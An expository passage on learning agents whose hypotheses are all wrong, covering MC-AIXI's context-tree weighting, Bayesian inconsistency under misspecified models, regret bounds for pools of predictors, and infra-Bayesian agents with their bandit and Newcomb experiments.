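Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation, by using a much narrower class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a tree. To predict the next bit of a percept, the agent reads back through the history from the most recent bit, taking a branch for each bit until it reaches a leaf. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed earlier visits to that leaf, the predicted probability of a 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

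There are 458,330 such trees with a depth of at most 5, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. The agent can nevertheless average over all of them exactly, with more weight on smaller trees. For a node *n* above the maximum depth, let *P*(*n*) be the probability that its estimator gives to the bits seen there, and let *n*0 and *n*1 be the two nodes below it. The weighted probability is

$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1).$$

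The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that continue. At the maximum depth, *P*_w equals *P*. Each new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit grows with the depth of the tree, not with the number of trees. To plan, the agent samples possible futures at random instead of averaging over all of them, and it samples promising actions more often.

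This class suits worlds in which the next percept depends on a limited number of recent steps, by a rule that never changes. None of these worlds is exactly in the class, because the forecasts of every tree keep shifting as data come in. Veness and colleagues show that this does no harm. For a class 𝓜 and a true environment μ, they bound the mixture's total expected squared error over *n* steps by

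$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal M}\big\{-\ln w(\rho)+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\big\},$$

where *w*(ρ) is the starting weight of ρ and *D*ₙ its total divergence from the truth. If the trees are deep enough, the divergence of the best one grows only like log *n*, so the average error per step tends to zero. An agent can therefore learn a world that is missing from its class if some hypothesis approaches it fast enough.

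MC-AIXI came close to the best possible result on eight small problems. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can accept a penalty to listen before opening one. This problem took 25,000 steps of experience and 10.6 seconds of search per action. A simplified form of poker took five million steps but only a tenth of a second per action. In a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The agent also had to be made to explore at random, because it could not plan far enough ahead to see the value of gathering information.

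Some very simple worlds lie outside this class. The trees can't learn that a door opens only if the agent pressed a button ten thousand steps earlier, or that the percept at step 2*t* repeats the one at step *t*. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's if one picks a suitable universal machine and suitable limits. Finding out which worlds a particular method can learn is more useful.

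### Updating when every hypothesis is false

The agent with three wrong coins ended up certain of the one closest to the truth. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that belief also concentrates on the closest hypotheses in infinite classes, provided the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and certain other conditions hold. Results can be worse when these conditions fail, or when the agent still has far too few observations for its belief to concentrate this way.

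In an example from Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, a Bayesian learner fits a curve to 100 points. About half of the points lie exactly at (0, 0). For the others, *x* is random between −1 and 1, and *y* is 0 plus some noise. The correct curve is a flat line at zero. The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50, which include the flat line, and its only mistake is to assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. Including the points at (0, 0) makes the learner's average curve wiggly and its predictions bad, even though those points lie exactly on the correct curve. Without them, the average curve is nearly flat.

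This happens because a mixture of bad hypotheses can forecast better than the best single hypothesis. Many wiggly curves that all pass close to (0, 0) agree there and disagree elsewhere. Their average forecast is therefore confident at *x* = 0 and uncertain at other points, which matches the real noise better than the flat line with constant noise does. Bayes' rule gives these curves weight because they forecast well together, although each one diverges more from the truth than the flat line does. To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise each likelihood to a power below 1, chosen from the data, so that the learner updates more slowly.

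An agent may also have no closest hypothesis to settle on. Suppose a device prints one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A short program can produce this sequence, but the share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. An agent that assumes a coin of constant bias ends each run by assigning a probability of about 2/3 to the symbol it has just seen, and then sees the other symbol for a run twice as long. Berk's theorem does not apply, because the outcomes are not independent draws from a fixed law.

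### Competing with a pool of predictors

One response is to stop assuming that one of the agent's hypotheses is true and require only that the agent do nearly as well as the best predictor in a given set. The universal mixture has such a regret bound but is uncomputable. Mixtures over smaller sets have the same kind of bound, and a computer can run some of them. A mixture of a million equally weighted predictors loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them on any sequence.

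For the device with the doubling runs, we can mix the coin rule equally with a predictor that gives a 99 per cent probability to a repeat of the last symbol. After 20 runs, or about a million symbols, the coin rule has lost roughly 963,000 bits and the repeating predictor about 15,300. The mixture has lost at most one bit more than the repeating predictor.

The bound requires no probability law, but it guarantees good predictions only if some predictor in the pool predicts well. Putnam's construction still gives a computable sequence on which the combined predictor loses at least about one bit per symbol. For a pool of a million predictors, the bound then implies that every member has also lost at least about *n* − 20 bits after *n* symbols, so none of them had found the pattern. Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that induction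 succeeds if any method does.

Guarantees of this type are harder to get for agents. All predictors in a pool face the same sequence, but an agent never sees the percepts that a different policy would have led to. Appel and Kosoy point to a family of environments in which an agent's regret, compared with the best choice in hindsight, must grow exponentially with the number of steps in each episode. Another approach adds to the regret bound a term that depends on how far the true environment is from the closest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires the model to be nearly right everywhere, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in certain regions.

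### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020, changes what a hypothesis is. In the version they analysed in 2025, a hypothesis *M* maps each action *a* to a closed, convex set *M*(*a*) of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set. Several hypotheses can therefore be true at once, some more precise than others.

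The agent values each action by the worst distribution in its set:

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbf E_\mu[\text{reward}].$$

If *M* is true, the agent can secure at least the largest of these values, max *f*ᴹ, in every round. Its regret after *T* rounds is *T* times this amount minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that fits *M*. A round may contain many steps, and an "action" is then a plan for the whole round.

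In the earlier example, every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits can be anything. Suppose that before each bit, the agent may buy a 55-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the bit it chooses comes next. Its hypothesis fixes the even-numbered bits and allows every distribution for the odd-numbered ones. Before an odd-numbered bit, any ticket loses 55 cents in the worst case, so the agent declines. Before each even-numbered bit, it buys a ticket on the bit it has just seen and gains 45 cents, whatever produces the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian agent would also have to forecast the odd-numbered bits, and a wrong forecast could lead it to buy losing tickets.

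The odd bits need not follow any fixed probability law. They might come from a person who watches the agent's bets and changes tactics in ways nobody could describe beforehand. Appel and Kosoy give similar examples. A robot may have good probabilities for how objects move but not for how people react to it, and a share-trading program may face rivals who learn from its past trades.

There is always some law that gives probability 1 to whatever actually happens, but it is available only afterwards, and it doesn't specify what would have followed other actions. If there is no fact about how a person would have reacted to a different action, no single environment in AIXI's sense is the true one. A set of distributions can describe the facts that do hold without specifying the rest.

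### Updating a set of laws

Applying Bayes' rule to each law in a set separately can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a signal is equally likely to be left or right under each of two laws, A and B. After a left signal, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.4 or a bet that yields 1 with probability 0.2 under A and 0.9 under B. After a right signal, the agent receives 1 under A and 0 under B.

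Before the signal, a plan to bet is worth 0.6 under A and 0.45 under B, so its worst case is 0.45. A plan to play safe is worth 0.7 under A and 0.2 under B, so its worst case is 0.2. The agent therefore plans to bet. But after the left signal, the bet has a worst case of 0.2 and the safe reward is 0.4, so the agent would play safe.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping track of the expected reward under each law after the right signal. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), each law carries a scale and an offset. Observing an event reduces the scale to the probability of that event and adds the expected reward from the excluded branches to the offset. After the left signal, law A has scale 0.5 and offset 0.5, while law B has scale 0.5 and offset 0. The bet is again worth 0.6 under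 A and 0.45 under B, and the safe choice is worth 0.7 and 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan. If there is only one law, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### What has been proved and what caution costs

Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret for this kind of learning. The bounds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than some power of the number of rounds below 1. For worlds with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length, their upper bound grows like the square root of the number of episodes *T*, while the earlier bound grew like *T* to the power 2/3. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on the average regret per episode falls by a factor of about 10, and the old one by a factor of less than 5. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether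 an efficient one can achieve the same growth rate is an open question.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with no changing state and only a few possible outcomes. In one test, arm 1 of a gambling machine gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does not switch even if arm 1 has done better so far, because arm 1's probability could fall to 0.3 at any step. If arm 1's probability stays at 0.7 and arm 2's at 0.4, the agent earns an average of 0.3 less per step than it would by pulling arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also choose arm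 2.

In another test, the agent does learn. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, and plans for the worst case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

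| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The experiment is clear evidence that caution increases regret in mostly safe worlds, where the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. It is weaker evidence about missing hypotheses, because every Bayesian agent in the table gave the true world a positive weight. The one that did badly had a poor prior, and a moderate prior would have been enough to avoid that result. The results imply that pulling the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses 0.4. A Bayesian agent that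 knew which arm was better would therefore avoid it whenever it gave a risky world a probability above 4 per cent.

Aryal and colleagues also ran their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. They add that their regret bounds are still linear, so the agent may keep losing a fixed amount per step.

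For every infra-Bayesian agent that runs on a computer, there is also a world where the action it chooses is never rewarded. Suppose there are two levers and the agent sometimes pulls each. Each lever then gives a reward after some histories and not after others. A hypothesis that treats every round alike must allow both outcomes for both levers, so it guarantees a reward of only 0. The agent has no regret relative to that guarantee, although another agent could have received a reward of 1 at every step.
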